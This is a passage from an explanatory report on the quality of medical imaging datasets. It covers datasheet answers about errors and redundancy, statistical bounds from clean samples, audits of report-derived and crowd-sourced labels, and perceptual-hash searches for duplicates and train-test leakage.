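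Makers can sometimes know that a "no" is correct because of how they built the dataset. If every exam question in it was already public, none are confidential, and nobody has to check. To know that a dataset has no wrong diagnoses, however, they would have to check every case with a method that never misses a mistake, and no method of reading medical images is that good.

If the makers looked for duplicates and found none, how much their "no" proves depends on how they searched. A plain comparison of files misses near-duplicates, so a "no" based on one means only that there are no exact copies. Readers need to know the method, how many items the makers checked and how they chose them.

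If the makers did not check for problems, their "no" is not evidence that the data has none. They may have answered in good faith because they had noticed no problems, but people rarely notice duplicates among a hundred thousand scans without searching for them.

How much a "no" proves depends on how many dataset makers search for duplicates before answering. Suppose that 50 datasets contain duplicates and 50 don't. Makers who search always find and disclose any duplicates, while makers who don't search write "no". If 20% of the makers in each group search, 10 of the datasets with duplicates come with a disclosure and 40 come with a "no". The 50 datasets without duplicates also come with a "no", so 40 of the 90 datasets with a "no" contain duplicates. The answer has lowered the probability of duplicates only from 50% to 44%. If 80% of makers search, 10 of the 60 datasets with a "no" contain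 duplicates, or 17%.

A reader who knows what share of dataset makers search can therefore work out how far to trust a "no". Datasheets don't record that share, and the conflicts within FEDMEKI's datasheet are a reason not to assume it is high.

### Which answers can outsiders test?

Users can easily check some datasheet answers, but others depend on records that never leave the hospital. Costa-jussà, Creus and colleagues (2020) met the same problem in *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets*, which adapts the datasheet for people who use translation datasets but did not create them. They dropped all the questions about preprocessing and most of those about collection, because users would rarely know the answers. They also merged the questions on subpopulations, identification and sensitive data into one and invited users to write whatever they knew.

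Medical datasets are different in one respect: a user can see that a file contains X-rays or blood tests, and so can answer the question on sensitive data at least in part. The answers in the five datasheets fall into these groups:

| What an outsider needs for a test | Answers |
|---|---|
| The data and published papers | No missing information; no redundancies; no sensitive data; no third-party restrictions |
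| Source records, or help from the hospital | No errors in diagnoses or measurements; no confidential data; no way to identify individuals; ethical review "N/A" |
| A clearer answer | Errors "not critical"; sources "already de-identified", with no method given; no "individual-specific information" |

A program can check some answers in the top row by counting empty fields or comparing images, and anyone can check others by reading a licence. A check may still show that an answer is unclear. Kulkarni and colleagues write that "All instances are complete", but by their own figures, 424 of the 590 examinations include a scan from before the contrast injection and 451 include a late scan called the delayed phase. They required only one scan from soon after the injection and at least one later scan, so the answer is true by their definition, but it would mislead a developer whose model needs all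 four scans.

Having the data is enough to check only part of a diagnosis. Other radiologists can reread the liver scans and check whether a rating follows the published criteria, since the ratings depend only on the images. Checking whether the patient really had cancer may require a biopsy result or later records. An outsider would also need the original chart to check a blood pressure reading in MIMIC-III.

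Identification is hard to test for a different reason. An outsider can try to link de-identified records to people, and researchers have succeeded with some kinds of medical image, but only someone who has the names can confirm a match. A failed attempt proves little, because someone else may have better data to link.

The answers in the bottom row are too vague to test as written. Wang and colleagues write that FEDMEKI has no "individual-specific information", and *EHRXQA* and *EHRSQL* make the same claim about their datasets. The claim may be true if it means that the data contain no names, but if it means no information about particular patients, it is false for FEDMEKI, because each intensive care sample holds one patient's measurements. Readers also cannot test whether errors are "not critical" without knowing the intended use.

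### How much can a clean sample show?

Makers who want to support a "no" on errors can check a random sample and report the result. Suppose that a share *p* of all the items have an error, and that a reviewer checks *n* items chosen at random and catches every error. The probability that the reviewer finds none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. If the true error rate were any higher, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

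*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

For example, a radiologist checks 300 images out of 100,000 and finds no errors. The upper bound on the error rate is 3/300, or 1%, so the whole dataset could contain about 1,000 errors, though it may contain far fewer or none. To lower the bound to 100 errors, the radiologist would have to check 3,000 images and find no errors.

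Reviewers also miss errors. If the check catches only a share *s* of them, each item has a probability of *ps* of showing a detectable error, and the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*ns*)

With *s* = 0.5, the same 300 clean images give a bound of 3/(300 × 0.5), or 2%. There could still be about 2,000 errors, and it would take 600 clean images to bring the bound back to 1%. If the check cannot catch a certain kind of error, *s* is zero for that kind and no sample size gives a bound. For instance, someone who checks only the grammar of questions won't find wrong diagnoses. Makers can estimate *s* by adding known errors to the sample and counting how many the reviewer catches.

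The sample also has to be drawn at random from the whole dataset. Kweon and colleagues chose their 200 questions at random, but only from those that leading models had answered incorrectly. This is a good way to find mistakes, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. But their figure of 2% for wrong official answers probably overstates the rate in the whole dataset. Checking only the clearest images would bias the estimate downward.

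A dataset collection needs a separate sample from each of its sources. In a random sample of 300 items from all of FEDMEKI, about 120 would come from the death-prediction task, but only about three from each task with 1,000 samples. The shortcut 3/*n* doesn't work for a sample as small as three, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the error rate even if all three items are clean. So 300 clean items could support a low error rate for FEDMEKI overall but provide almost no evidence about its image questions or its ECG noise.

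None of the five datasheets gives all three of a sample size, a detection rate and a result for errors in the whole dataset. *KorMedMCQA* comes closest, with its review of 200 questions.

### Is a false answer better than none?

The datasheet still has a reasonable defence. Gebru and colleagues wanted makers to reflect on their work, and did not present the answers as proof. A maker who has to consider whether patients are identifiable may take more care, even if the written answer is poor. A false answer also puts a named team on record, so others know whom to hold responsible.

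The evidence that datasheets prompt reflection is mixed. Kulkarni and colleagues clearly thought hard about errors, and Lee and colleagues took an extra step to protect patients, although they might have done so without a datasheet. The FEDMEKI answer on errors is evidence against reflection, since it covers 2% of the samples and matches an older datasheet word for word. The question on identification cannot prompt reflection when it is left out. Kulkarni and colleagues listed eight problems in one answer but gave a single word in others, so the same team can reflect on some questions and not on others.

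The argument from responsibility is stronger but works best for specific answers. In their sample datasheet, Gebru and colleagues wrote that "any errors that were introduced are our fault". Wang and colleagues accept "all responsibility" for violations of rights and licences, and invite the creators of the source datasets to report licence problems. The *ECG-QA* team makes a similar statement about rights. Neither statement mentions wrong diagnoses or false answers in a datasheet.

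A bare "no" can also mean either that no duplicates exist or that the dataset's makers looked and found none. An outsider who finds 500 duplicates refutes only the first claim, and makers who never looked can reply that they knew of none. An answer such as "we compared all images with this program and found no copies" is much easier to check, because an outsider can run the program again.

Responsibility weakens further when dataset makers refer readers to the source papers. Kulkarni and colleagues do this in nine answers, including those on confidentiality, consent and the impact on patients. This is often honest, since the hospitals that collected the scans know more about consent than the people who reused them. But if the source papers do not contain the answer either, the reader has to check four publications to find that out.

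A false answer still has one advantage over a blank, because a critic can quote it, show that it is wrong and ask the makers to correct it. All five datasheets give a contact for such requests. But someone has to check the answer first, and until then a developer who trusts it is worse off than one who found the field empty and checked the data.

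## Are there errors and noise? What checks of labels and images found

The likely errors in a medical label depend on how the dataset's makers obtained it. They may have used biopsy results, asked experts to read the images, run a program over written reports, or copied the caption from a textbook or website.

### How labels arise and go wrong

A biopsy usually gives the firmest diagnosis, because a pathologist examines the tissue. But doctors mostly take biopsies when something worries them, so a dataset restricted to biopsy-confirmed cases will contain few harmless ones. Many dataset makers therefore combine several methods of diagnosis. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) describes HAM10000, a set of 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions. Some of its diagnoses come from tissue samples, and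 others from microscopy of the living skin, follow-up visits or expert consensus.

Pathologists can also misread tissue. For *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, two of them re-read 1,555 randomly chosen images from a dataset of tissue types. They graded each label as consistent, partly deviating or severely mismatched. In one image labelled as connective tissue, both saw mucus. Their agreement with the original labels was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

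κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

How much experts agree when they label images by eye depends on the task. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) note in *In the Picture* that experts differ little when outlining a large, mostly healthy organ such as the liver. Two radiologists may also see the same shadow on a chest X-ray but record different findings, because "opacity" means different things in different countries and some languages have no direct translation for it.

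Having experts read images is expensive, and datasets labelled entirely this way often have fewer than 1,000 images, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The makers of the largest chest X-ray datasets instead used programs to extract labels from reports that radiologists had already written for patient care. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* lists five datasets that rely mainly on this method, with more than a million images in total. The programs can misread ambiguous terms, grammatical mistakes made by hurried radiologists, and the many ways radiologists express doubt. Even a program that read every report correctly would miss anything the radiologist saw but did not write down.

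A caption from an online atlas is the weakest of these sources. Anyone who copies it also copies any mistakes the atlas editor made, and usually has no patient record or test result to check it against.

### Two audits of labels taken from reports

Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, checked whether the labels in CT-RATE, a public dataset of chest CT scans, match the reports they came from. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 to mark each of 18 abnormalities as present or absent in 24,434 reports. The model's answers matched 96.4% of the existing labels overall, but only 79.4% for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), which accounted for about 5,000 of the roughly 15,800 disagreements. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.31 for lymphadenopathy. This implies that random labels with the same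 frequencies would have matched on about 70% of reports.

A disagreement between the model's label and CT-RATE's does not show which is wrong, so two radiologists reviewed 200 disagreements. They found both labels acceptable in four. In the rest, they sided with the model in 91 of 99 disagreements about lymph nodes and 72 of 97 about other abnormalities. In some of the lymph node cases, the report mentioned only nodes of a few millimetres, which CT-RATE had labelled abnormal. But the radiologists sided with CT-RATE in 25 of the 97 other disagreements, so replacing every disputed label with the model's would introduce new errors.

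This audit compares labels with text, so it cannot detect anything the reports left out. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, had radiologists look at the images from 2,160 chest X-ray examinations in MIMIC-CXR, one of the five large datasets. The team matched 1,080 patients who had an enlarged heart with 1,080 who did not. The dataset's labels, which programs had extracted from the reports, identified 14 of the 1,080 enlarged hearts. In 55 of the 1,066 missed cases, the report explicitly ruled out an enlarged heart. In the other 1,011, the report did not mention one, and the team counted "not mentioned" as "absent".

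Across the whole sample, the labels matched the radiologists' readings on 51% of examinations, compared with 50% expected by chance (kappa 0.01). Agreement was higher but still low for fluid around the lungs (kappa 0.32) and collapsed lung tissue (kappa 0.12).

These numbers do not give an error rate for MIMIC-CXR as a whole. The team chose the even split between patients with and without an enlarged heart, and 1,998 of the 2,160 examinations had the label "No Finding", so the sample contains very few reports that list any abnormality. The team does not report how often its radiologists agreed with each other, and some of the missed cases may have been mild. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues suggest that hospital radiologists answer the urgent question and leave out stable or minor findings. This is reasonable in a report for a colleague, but a developer who reads every omission as "absent"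 will teach a model that many enlarged hearts are normal.

### Fitzpatrick17k and its makers' own check

Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. Groh, Harris and colleagues built it to test whether models work equally well on light and dark skin (*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, 2021). They took the photographs and diagnoses from two online atlases, 12,672 from DermaAmin and 3,905 from Atlas Dermatologico, and state that the diagnoses are not known to be confirmed by biopsy. Annotators then added each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest).

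As a quality check, a dermatologist graded a random sample of 504 images:

| Dermatologist's judgment | Share of 504 images |
|---|---|
| Clearly shows the labelled condition | 69.0% |
| Might show it, but would need further tests | 19.2% |
| Resembles it, but is not clearly diagnostic | 6.3% |
| Wrong label | 3.4% |
| Other | 2.0% |

A second dermatologist examined the same images and confirmed the error rate of 3.4%, or 17 images. Allowing for chance in sampling, the rate for the whole collection would be roughly 2% to 5%, or about 350 to 880 wrong diagnoses. Groh and colleagues reported a sample size and a result for the whole dataset, which is more than any of the five datasheets compared earlier reports about errors.

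A random sample of images is almost useless for finding duplicates, because both copies have to be in it. With 504 of 16,577 images sampled, the chance of that for any given pair is about (504/16,577)², or 0.09%. Even if the collection contained 1,400 duplicate pairs, the sample would be expected to include both copies from only one or two of them.

### One picture with two diagnoses

Abhishek and colleagues searched for duplicates by comparing every image with every other, about 137 million pairs. A program turned each image into a list of numbers that summarises its content, then scored how similar the lists were. 1,425 pairs scored above 0.95. A reviewer checked them all and found 1,402 duplicates, 16 false alarms and 7 unclear cases. A second reviewer agreed on 1,419 of the 1,425. Some copies were smaller, cropped or mirrored, and some pairs showed the same skin with and without the camera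 flash. No two files in the collection are identical, so a search for identical files would have found none of these copies.

In 93 of the 1,425 pairs, the two images have different diagnoses. If the same picture has two diagnoses that exclude each other, at least one diagnosis must be wrong. Finding this kind of error doesn't require a new medical opinion, and a reviewer with no medical training can confirm that the pictures are the same.

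The method does not show which of two conflicting diagnoses is wrong, and two copies with the same diagnosis may both be wrong. Different names do not always conflict. For example, the 114 conditions include both "basal cell carcinoma" and "basal cell carcinoma morpheiform", which is a form of it. A few duplicated photographs show several people, so the two labels might refer to different patients.

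The 93 conflicts also allow a rough estimate of the error rate. Suppose that a share *e* of all diagnoses is wrong and that errors strike the two copies independently. A pair then conflicts when exactly one copy is wrong, which has a probability of

2*e*(1 − *e*)

Setting this equal to 93/1,425, or 6.5%, gives *e* ≈ 3.4%, the same as the dermatologists' figure. Such a close match is partly luck. If an atlas reused a caption along with its picture, any error in the caption appears in both copies without creating a conflict, which makes the estimate too low. Overlapping disease names bias it upward.

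Abhishek and colleagues also looked at a looser threshold, and of the 6,622 pairs with a score above 0.90, 2,498 have different diagnoses and 4,030 have different skin types. These mismatches are much weaker evidence of errors, because the reviewers did not confirm the additional pairs one by one. Between 0.90 and 0.95, 46% of pairs have different diagnoses, compared with 6.5% above 0.95. The most likely explanation is that many of the additional pairs are different photographs that look alike, which may well have different diagnoses.

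The skin type labels are unreliable even among the near-certain copies. The two labels differ in 803 of the 1,425 pairs (56%), by more than one step in 199 pairs and by four steps in some. Lighting explains part of this. The disagreement is also consistent with Groh and colleagues' comparison of their annotators with a dermatologist on 312 images. Depending on the skin type, the annotators matched the dermatologist on 25% to 59% of images and came within one step on 71% to 85%. Developers who use these labels to compare a model's accuracy on light and dark skin should therefore group neighbouring types together, as *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* did.

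Some of the images do not show skin. Abhishek and colleagues ranked the images by how much each differed from the rest, and found leaves, trees, rodents, insects and poultry, along with X-rays and microscope slides. The dataset does not mark these images as irrelevant.

To clean the collection, they removed the irrelevant images and kept one copy from each group of duplicates. They removed the whole group if its copies had conflicting labels. They had tried to settle conflicts by looking up the diagnoses in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, but 8 of the 114 had no match and 29 had only a partial one. A dermatologist could have relabelled the images, but would have had no biopsy to confirm the new labels. The cleaned version has 11,394 images, 31% fewer than the original.

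The cleaning also left only 215 of the 348 images that the dermatologist had graded as clearly diagnostic, which Groh and colleagues had used as one of their test sets. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* still measures diagnostic accuracy on all 348, and *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* uses the full 16,577 images.

### CleanPatrick: half a million votes on the same pictures

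CleanPatrick, a 2025 benchmark for data-cleaning software, re-examined Fitzpatrick17k on a much larger scale. It collected 496,377 yes/no votes from 933 medical crowd workers, who competed for small cash prizes in an app. The workers judged whether an image was off-topic, whether two images were near-duplicates, and whether a diagnosis was clearly wrong. They were told to accept a diagnosis that was unlikely but possible. Each item received about ten votes on average.

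Crowd workers vary in skill, so the makers did not simply count votes. They used a statistical model in which the probability that a worker votes "yes, there is a problem" is

1 / (1 + e^(−*cb*))

Here *c* is the worker's ability. The sign of *b* shows whether the image has the problem, and its size shows how easy that is to see. For an image with *b* = 1, a worker with an ability of 2 votes "yes" 88% of the time. A worker with an ability of 0 is guessing, so their vote carries no information. If *c* is negative, the worker tends to be wrong, and the model counts their vote in reverse. The model uses all the votes to estimate each worker's ability and the probability that each image has the problem.

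Three dermatologists then judged 400 items for each problem. The makers used these verdicts to choose cut-offs, between 0.72 and 0.77, for the estimated probability above which an image counted as flawed.

| Problem | Images affected | Agreement among dermatologists (1 = perfect) | Dermatologists' majority agreed with the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 613 (4%) | 0.60 | 96% |
| Near-duplicate | 3,556 (21%) | 0.91 | 96% |
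| Wrong diagnosis | 5,346 (32%) | 0.42 | 67% |

CleanPatrick sorts the duplicates into 2,389 groups, close to the 2,297 that Abhishek and colleagues found with different software and reviewers, so this result is reliable. The 4% of images counted as off-topic include badly blurred photographs and extreme close-ups as well as pictures of other things, so that figure covers some of what would count as noise in a datasheet.

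The 32% estimate for wrong diagnoses needs more caution. It is almost ten times the 3.4% from the original check, and chance in a sample of 504 can't explain so large a gap. CleanPatrick's own dermatologists, by majority vote, judged the diagnosis clearly wrong for only 33 of their 400 images, or 8%. The makers chose those 400 to cover the whole range of estimated probabilities, so 8% is not an exact rate for the collection, but it is hard to reconcile with 32%. The 67% agreement with the dermatologists is also weak, since marking all 400 diagnoses as correct would have matched their judgments on 92%.

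Despite the instructions, the crowd may have flagged pictures that do not clearly show the labelled disease. In the original check, 31% of images were not clearly diagnostic, close to CleanPatrick's 32%. The share of plainly wrong diagnoses is probably nearer to the dermatologists' figures of 3% and 8%.

CleanPatrick also shows that software is much better at finding duplicates than wrong diagnoses. The best program for duplicates ranked a true pair above a false one 92% of the time. The best program for wrong diagnoses ranked a misdiagnosed image above a correctly diagnosed one only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Doubtful verdicts from the crowd may explain part of that low score, but the same program scored only 56% against the dermatologists' verdicts.

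### Errors or honest disagreement?

Three dermatologists agreed poorly on which diagnoses were wrong, so many of the "errors" may be differences of opinion. A photograph of a red patch, for example, may fit several diseases. However, an audit can be designed to tell a wrong label from an uncertain one.

The simplest way to separate uncertain labels from wrong ones is to give reviewers more than two answers. Groh and colleagues had separate grades for images that might show the condition and for labels that were wrong. If their dermatologist had been limited to "right" and "wrong", the 25.5% of images in the two middle grades would have been marked one or the other, and the error rate could have been anywhere from 3.4% to 29%.

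*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) describes a review by seventeen chest radiologists, from ten institutions in four countries, of labels that a language model had extracted from reports. Three of them independently judged the labels for each X-ray, choosing "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". "Agree Mostly" was for labels that were plausible but open to interpretation, such as a faint spot on the lung. The radiologists could not be swayed by the original report, which they did not see, but seeing the proposed labels may have made them more likely to agree.

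If several readers all reject a label and name the same alternative, the label is probably wrong, while a split suggests that the image is ambiguous. With only three readers, however, all may reject a label by chance. If each reader has a one-half probability of rejecting it, all three will do so one time in eight. With ten readers, that falls to about one in a thousand.

The amount of real ambiguity an audit finds also depends on what its reviewers judge. Yamagishi and colleagues let their radiologists answer that both labels were acceptable, and the radiologists did so in only 4 of 200 disputes. But they were judging what a report said, which is usually easier than judging what an image shows.

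If readers still disagree and there is no biopsy or later scan to settle the diagnosis, dataset makers can publish every reader's answer instead of a single label. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues recommend measuring disagreement on a small set of images before the main labelling, so that makers know how many readers they need and how much accuracy to expect.

The objection also does not justify answering "no" to a datasheet's question about errors and noise, because a label that competent doctors disagree on is noisy even if nobody can prove it wrong.

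## Are there redundancies? What searches for duplicates found

As with Fitzpatrick17k, a random sample is of little use for finding duplicates, because both copies have to be in it. A 1% sample has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both members of a given pair (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, searched 564,885 three-dimensional scans, such as CT and MRI, from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,487 duplicate pairs. A reviewer who took a 1% sample of their collection would have about 5,650 scans but both members of only about 12 pairs. At most about 24 of the sampled scans (0.4%) would have a copy in the sample, although 11.5% of the scans in the whole collection have one. Finding them would take about 16 million comparisons, because the reviewer would have to compare every sampled scan with every other.

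A sample without duplicates would not prove much either. As with the 3/*n* rule for label errors, a clean sample becomes unlikely only when the expected number of duplicate pairs in it is above three. A 1% sample includes both members of about one pair in 10,000, so the collection could contain about 30,000 duplicate pairs before a clean sample became unlikely. This figure is only a rough guide because it assumes that the pairs are independent.

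A reviewer can detect duplicates from a sample by comparing each scan in it with the entire collection. The reviewer would then find copies of about 650 of the 5,650 sampled scans. Nobody can compare thousands of scans with half a million others by eye, so the comparison requires a program.

### From checksums to perceptual hashes

The simplest duplicate searches compare checksums, which are short codes calculated from all the bytes in a file. The common kinds, such as MD5 and SHA-256, produce an unrelated code if even one byte changes. Two files with the same checksum are almost certainly identical, but a copy gets a new checksum if someone compresses it again, converts it to another format or edits a date stored in the file.

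A checksum search finds only files that are identical byte for byte, so it can miss most of the copies in a medical dataset. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited the Nickparvar dataset, a widely used set of 7,023 brain MRI images. None of its 1,600 test images is byte-identical to a training image, but 460 (28.8%) have a near-duplicate in the training set. In SARTAJ, another brain MRI dataset, a checksum search finds copies of 88 of the 394 test images, while a comparison of the pictures finds copies of 259. *LENS-GRF* (2026) reports that a SHA-256 checksum search found identical files in different parts of a dataset of acne photographs, and notes that files with different checksums may still be recropped copies or show the same participant.

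A perceptual hash is a code that stays the same, or nearly so, when a picture changes only slightly. Kirchhoff and colleagues calculated theirs in three steps and then compared the results:

1. Shrink the scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 points, whatever its original size. This leaves 4,096 brightness values and discards fine detail.
2. Find the median, the value that half of the points exceed.
3. Write 1 for each point above the median and 0 for every other point. The result is a string of 4,096 bits.
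4. Count the positions at which the strings for two scans differ. This count is called the Hamming distance.

They treated two scans as duplicates if no more than 100 of the 4,096 bits differed, or 2.4%.

A scan with eight points is enough to show how the method behaves. In the first row below, the median is 45, halfway between the two middle values, 40 and 50.

| Version of the scan | Brightness values | Hash | Bits that differ |
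|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 80, 35, 60, 20, 90, 50, 40 | 01010110 | – |
| Every value raised by 10 | 22, 90, 45, 70, 30, 100, 60, 50 | 01010110 | 0 |
| Values above 70 cut to 70 | 12, 70, 35, 60, 20, 70, 50, 40 | 01010110 | 0 |
| Two values altered by compression | 12, 80, 35, 60, 20, 90, 44, 46 | 01010101 | 2 |
| Cropped, so that values move one place | 80, 35, 60, 20, 90, 50, 40, 15 | 10101100 | 6 |

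All four altered versions would have new checksums. But brightening the scan raises the median along with the points, so the hash stays the same. Small errors affect the hash only at points close to the median. Cropping changes it much more, because it moves each value to a different position in the string.

A 4,096-bit hash takes up 512 bytes, and calculating it requires no patient details, so researchers can share hashes without sharing the scans. Kirchhoff and colleagues put about 526,000 of their hashes online. Dataset makers can calculate hashes on their own computers and compare them with this list.

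The 564,885 scans form about 160 billion possible pairs. To avoid comparing them all, Kirchhoff and colleagues used an index that quickly retrieves the hashes most likely to be close to a given one. Such an index can miss matches, so they tested it on 50,000 randomly chosen scans. An exhaustive search found that 5,552 of these had a match in another dataset within 100 bits, and the index found the closest match for 5,539 of them (99.8%). Very few of the duplicates that the search missed can be due to using the index.

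### Duplicates among half a million scans

| Result of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans searched | 564,885 |
| Duplicate pairs found | 118,487 |
| – by the perceptual hash | 56,051 |
| – by adapted searches and manual tracing | 62,436 |
| Scans with at least one duplicate | 64,888 |
| Copies removed | 40,635 |
| Scans left | 524,250 |

There are more pairs than duplicated scans because each copy pairs with every other copy. For example, five copies of one scan make ten pairs. Removing the extra copies shrank the collection by 7.2%.

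The standard hash found fewer than half of the known pairs. To find the rest, Kirchhoff and colleagues had to adapt the method to particular datasets, for instance by cutting off extreme brightness values before hashing, or trace overlaps between datasets by hand. A dataset maker who uses only the standard hash could therefore miss many copies.

The overlap also affects far more datasets than one would expect from the 7.2% figure. Of the 1,034 datasets, 782 come from OpenNeuro, a repository of brain-imaging studies. Kirchhoff and colleagues counted these as one, leaving 253 datasets, of which 136 (54%) share at least one scan with another. The largest cluster links 107 datasets, directly or through others, because makers build new datasets from old ones.

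Duplicates give some patients more weight than others in training. They also make a collection look larger than it is, which can mislead researchers studying how much more data improves a model. The most direct danger is data leakage. A developer who trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another may wrongly assume the test cases are new. Vangala and colleagues found that 82.9% of the images in SARTAJ are also in the Nickparvar dataset, so testing a Nickparvar-trained model on SARTAJ mostly measures its performance on images from its own dataset. Removing the overlapping images leaves only 559 of SARTAJ's 3,264 for an outside test.

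### How many duplicates did the search miss?

Kirchhoff and colleagues checked 5,000 pairs by hand, each a scan and the closest match the index had found for it. Of the 1,000 pairs the hash had flagged as duplicates, 989 were duplicates. Of the 4,000 it had not flagged, 974 were duplicates too. The hash is therefore much less reliable when it doesn't flag a pair than when it does.

The sample cannot support the conclusion that a quarter of all unflagged scans have an undiscovered copy, because Kirchhoff and colleagues stratified it by distance, choosing how many pairs to draw from each distance range. The share of pairs in each range can therefore differ between the sample and the collection, and the share of duplicates depends strongly on distance. Duplicates made up 14% of the sampled pairs more than 200 bits apart and 8% of those more than 300 bits apart.

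Suppose 40% of the unflagged pairs just above the threshold are duplicates, compared with 8% of the more distant ones. A sample with equal numbers from both groups would contain 24% duplicates. But if only a tenth of all unflagged pairs in the collection are just above the threshold, the true share is about 11% (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 8%). Scaling up the 974 would require knowing how many pairs the collection has at each distance and how many of them Kirchhoff and colleagues drew.

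Some of the 974 may also be among the 62,436 pairs that the adapted searches and manual tracing found. Many of the missed pairs are duplicates only in a broad sense, because they show the same patient at different times after a contrast injection or are two images that a scanner calculated from the same measurements with different settings. Kirchhoff and colleagues acknowledge that scans from different contrast phases are not strictly duplicates, but counted them because they carry similar risks in training and testing. The hash would have missed fewer pairs under a narrower definition.

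The third common group consists of scans that someone cropped or otherwise altered before adding them to a collection. To measure how well the hash matches such scans to their originals, Kirchhoff and colleagues altered 883 CT scans themselves. The hash recognised 96.2% of the scans after they cut off extreme brightness values. It recognised only 8.7% after they cropped two voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) from each side and 7.8% after they added a two-voxel border, although few people would notice either change by eye.

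In the same test, which made 778,806 comparisons for each alteration, the hash never matched an altered scan to a different original. Kirchhoff and colleagues chose a strict threshold so they could trust the matches, and they present 118,487 as a lower bound. A looser threshold would find more copies but also produce more false matches.

Other hashes have the opposite problem and flag different images as copies. Vangala and colleagues tried a common 64-bit hash, counting two images as copies if their hashes differed by no more than five bits. As a control, they ran it on a set of children's chest X-rays in which neither checksums nor a comparison of pixels had found any overlap between training and test images. The hash flagged 93% of the test images as copies. Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy in nearly the same position, and 64 bits are too few to tell them apart.

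Vangala and colleagues therefore switched to a finer comparison. They shrank each image to 64 × 64 pixels, subtracted its average brightness, and scaled the result so that the squares of all its values added up to 1. The similarity of two images is then

ρ = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*₄₀₉₆*b*₄₀₉₆

where *a* and *b* are the scaled pixel values of the two images. Identical images have a ρ of 1, and so do images that differ only in overall brightness or contrast. Vangala and colleagues counted a pair as duplicates if ρ was at least 0.98. Raising the threshold to 0.995 lowered the number of affected Nickparvar test images only from 460 to 432, so the result does not depend much on the exact cut-off.

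Dataset makers who answer "no" because a perceptual hash found no duplicates should state which hash they used, what threshold they set, and how well the hash detected known copies.

### DermaMNIST: the same lesions in training and testing

DermaMNIST is a simplified version of HAM10000, the set of 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions. Its makers shrank the photographs to 28 × 28 pixels and divided them into a training part, a test part and a small validation part for choosing between versions of a model. The photographs show only 7,470 lesions, because HAM10000 includes two or more photographs of 1,956 of them, from different angles or at different magnifications. DermaMNIST's makers did not keep photographs of the same lesion in the same part, and Abhishek and colleagues found that 886 images of 641 lesions overlap between the training and test parts.

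Users could not have discovered this from DermaMNIST alone, because it comes without file names. Abhishek and colleagues had to ask its makers which photograph went into which part before they could look up the lesion numbers in HAM10000's metadata.

Those lesion numbers were almost complete. Abhishek and colleagues also compared the photographs themselves, reviewed the 1,000 most similar pairs, and found 18 in which the same lesion had two different numbers. Five of these pairs were split between the training and test sets. All 18 were among the 500 most similar pairs, so there are probably few others.

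To correct the dataset, they moved photographs of shared lesions into the training part. They also made an extended version, which uses all 10,015 photographs, or low-resolution copies of them, for training and takes its test images from a separate set released for a 2018 competition. They trained the same two kinds of model on each version. The results below are for the smaller model with 28 × 28 images. The three versions ranked in the same order with the larger model.

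| Version | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with leakage | 7,007 | 2,005 | 73.5% |
| Corrected | 8,215 | 1,227 | 82.5% |
| Extended, with an outside test set | 10,015 | 1,511 | 67.6% |

Accuracy rose by nine percentage points after the correction, even though removing leakage should make a test harder. One likely reason is that the corrected version has 17% more training images. The correction also removed 778 of the 2,005 test images. If lesions with several photographs are harder to diagnose than others, removing them would raise accuracy even though the model had already seen those lesions in training. For these reasons, Abhishek and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two scores.

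For models that take larger images, the original benchmark enlarged the 28 × 28 versions to 224 × 224 pixels, which blurred them, while Abhishek and colleagues shrank the full-size photographs directly.

Accuracy on the extended version is six points below the original score, but this gap does not measure leakage either. The extended version's test images come from outside HAM10000, and a model may do worse on them because the cameras, clinics or patients are unfamiliar. Its larger training set, however, should help the model. The comparison cannot separate these effects from any effect of removing the leakage.

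### Does leakage always raise the score?

To isolate the effect of leakage, researchers would train a model twice on equal numbers of similar images, once with copies of some test images and once without, and compare the two scores on the same test set.

Vangala and colleagues came closer to this than the DermaMNIST comparison by keeping the training fixed. They trained nine kinds of model on the Nickparvar training set, three times each, then scored every model on all 1,600 test images and again on the 1,140 without a near-duplicate in training. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each diagnosis, averaged 0.9 points higher without the duplicated images. For models that scored above 90%, it changed by no more than about 0.3 points.

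The leakage may still have had an effect despite this result. If the duplicated images are harder than the others, a model could have memorised them and still scored no better on them. Vangala and colleagues tried to measure the difficulty with two models not trained on any of these datasets. One was 3.5 points more accurate on the duplicated images than on the rest, and the other was 10.1 points less accurate, so they did not use the comparison.

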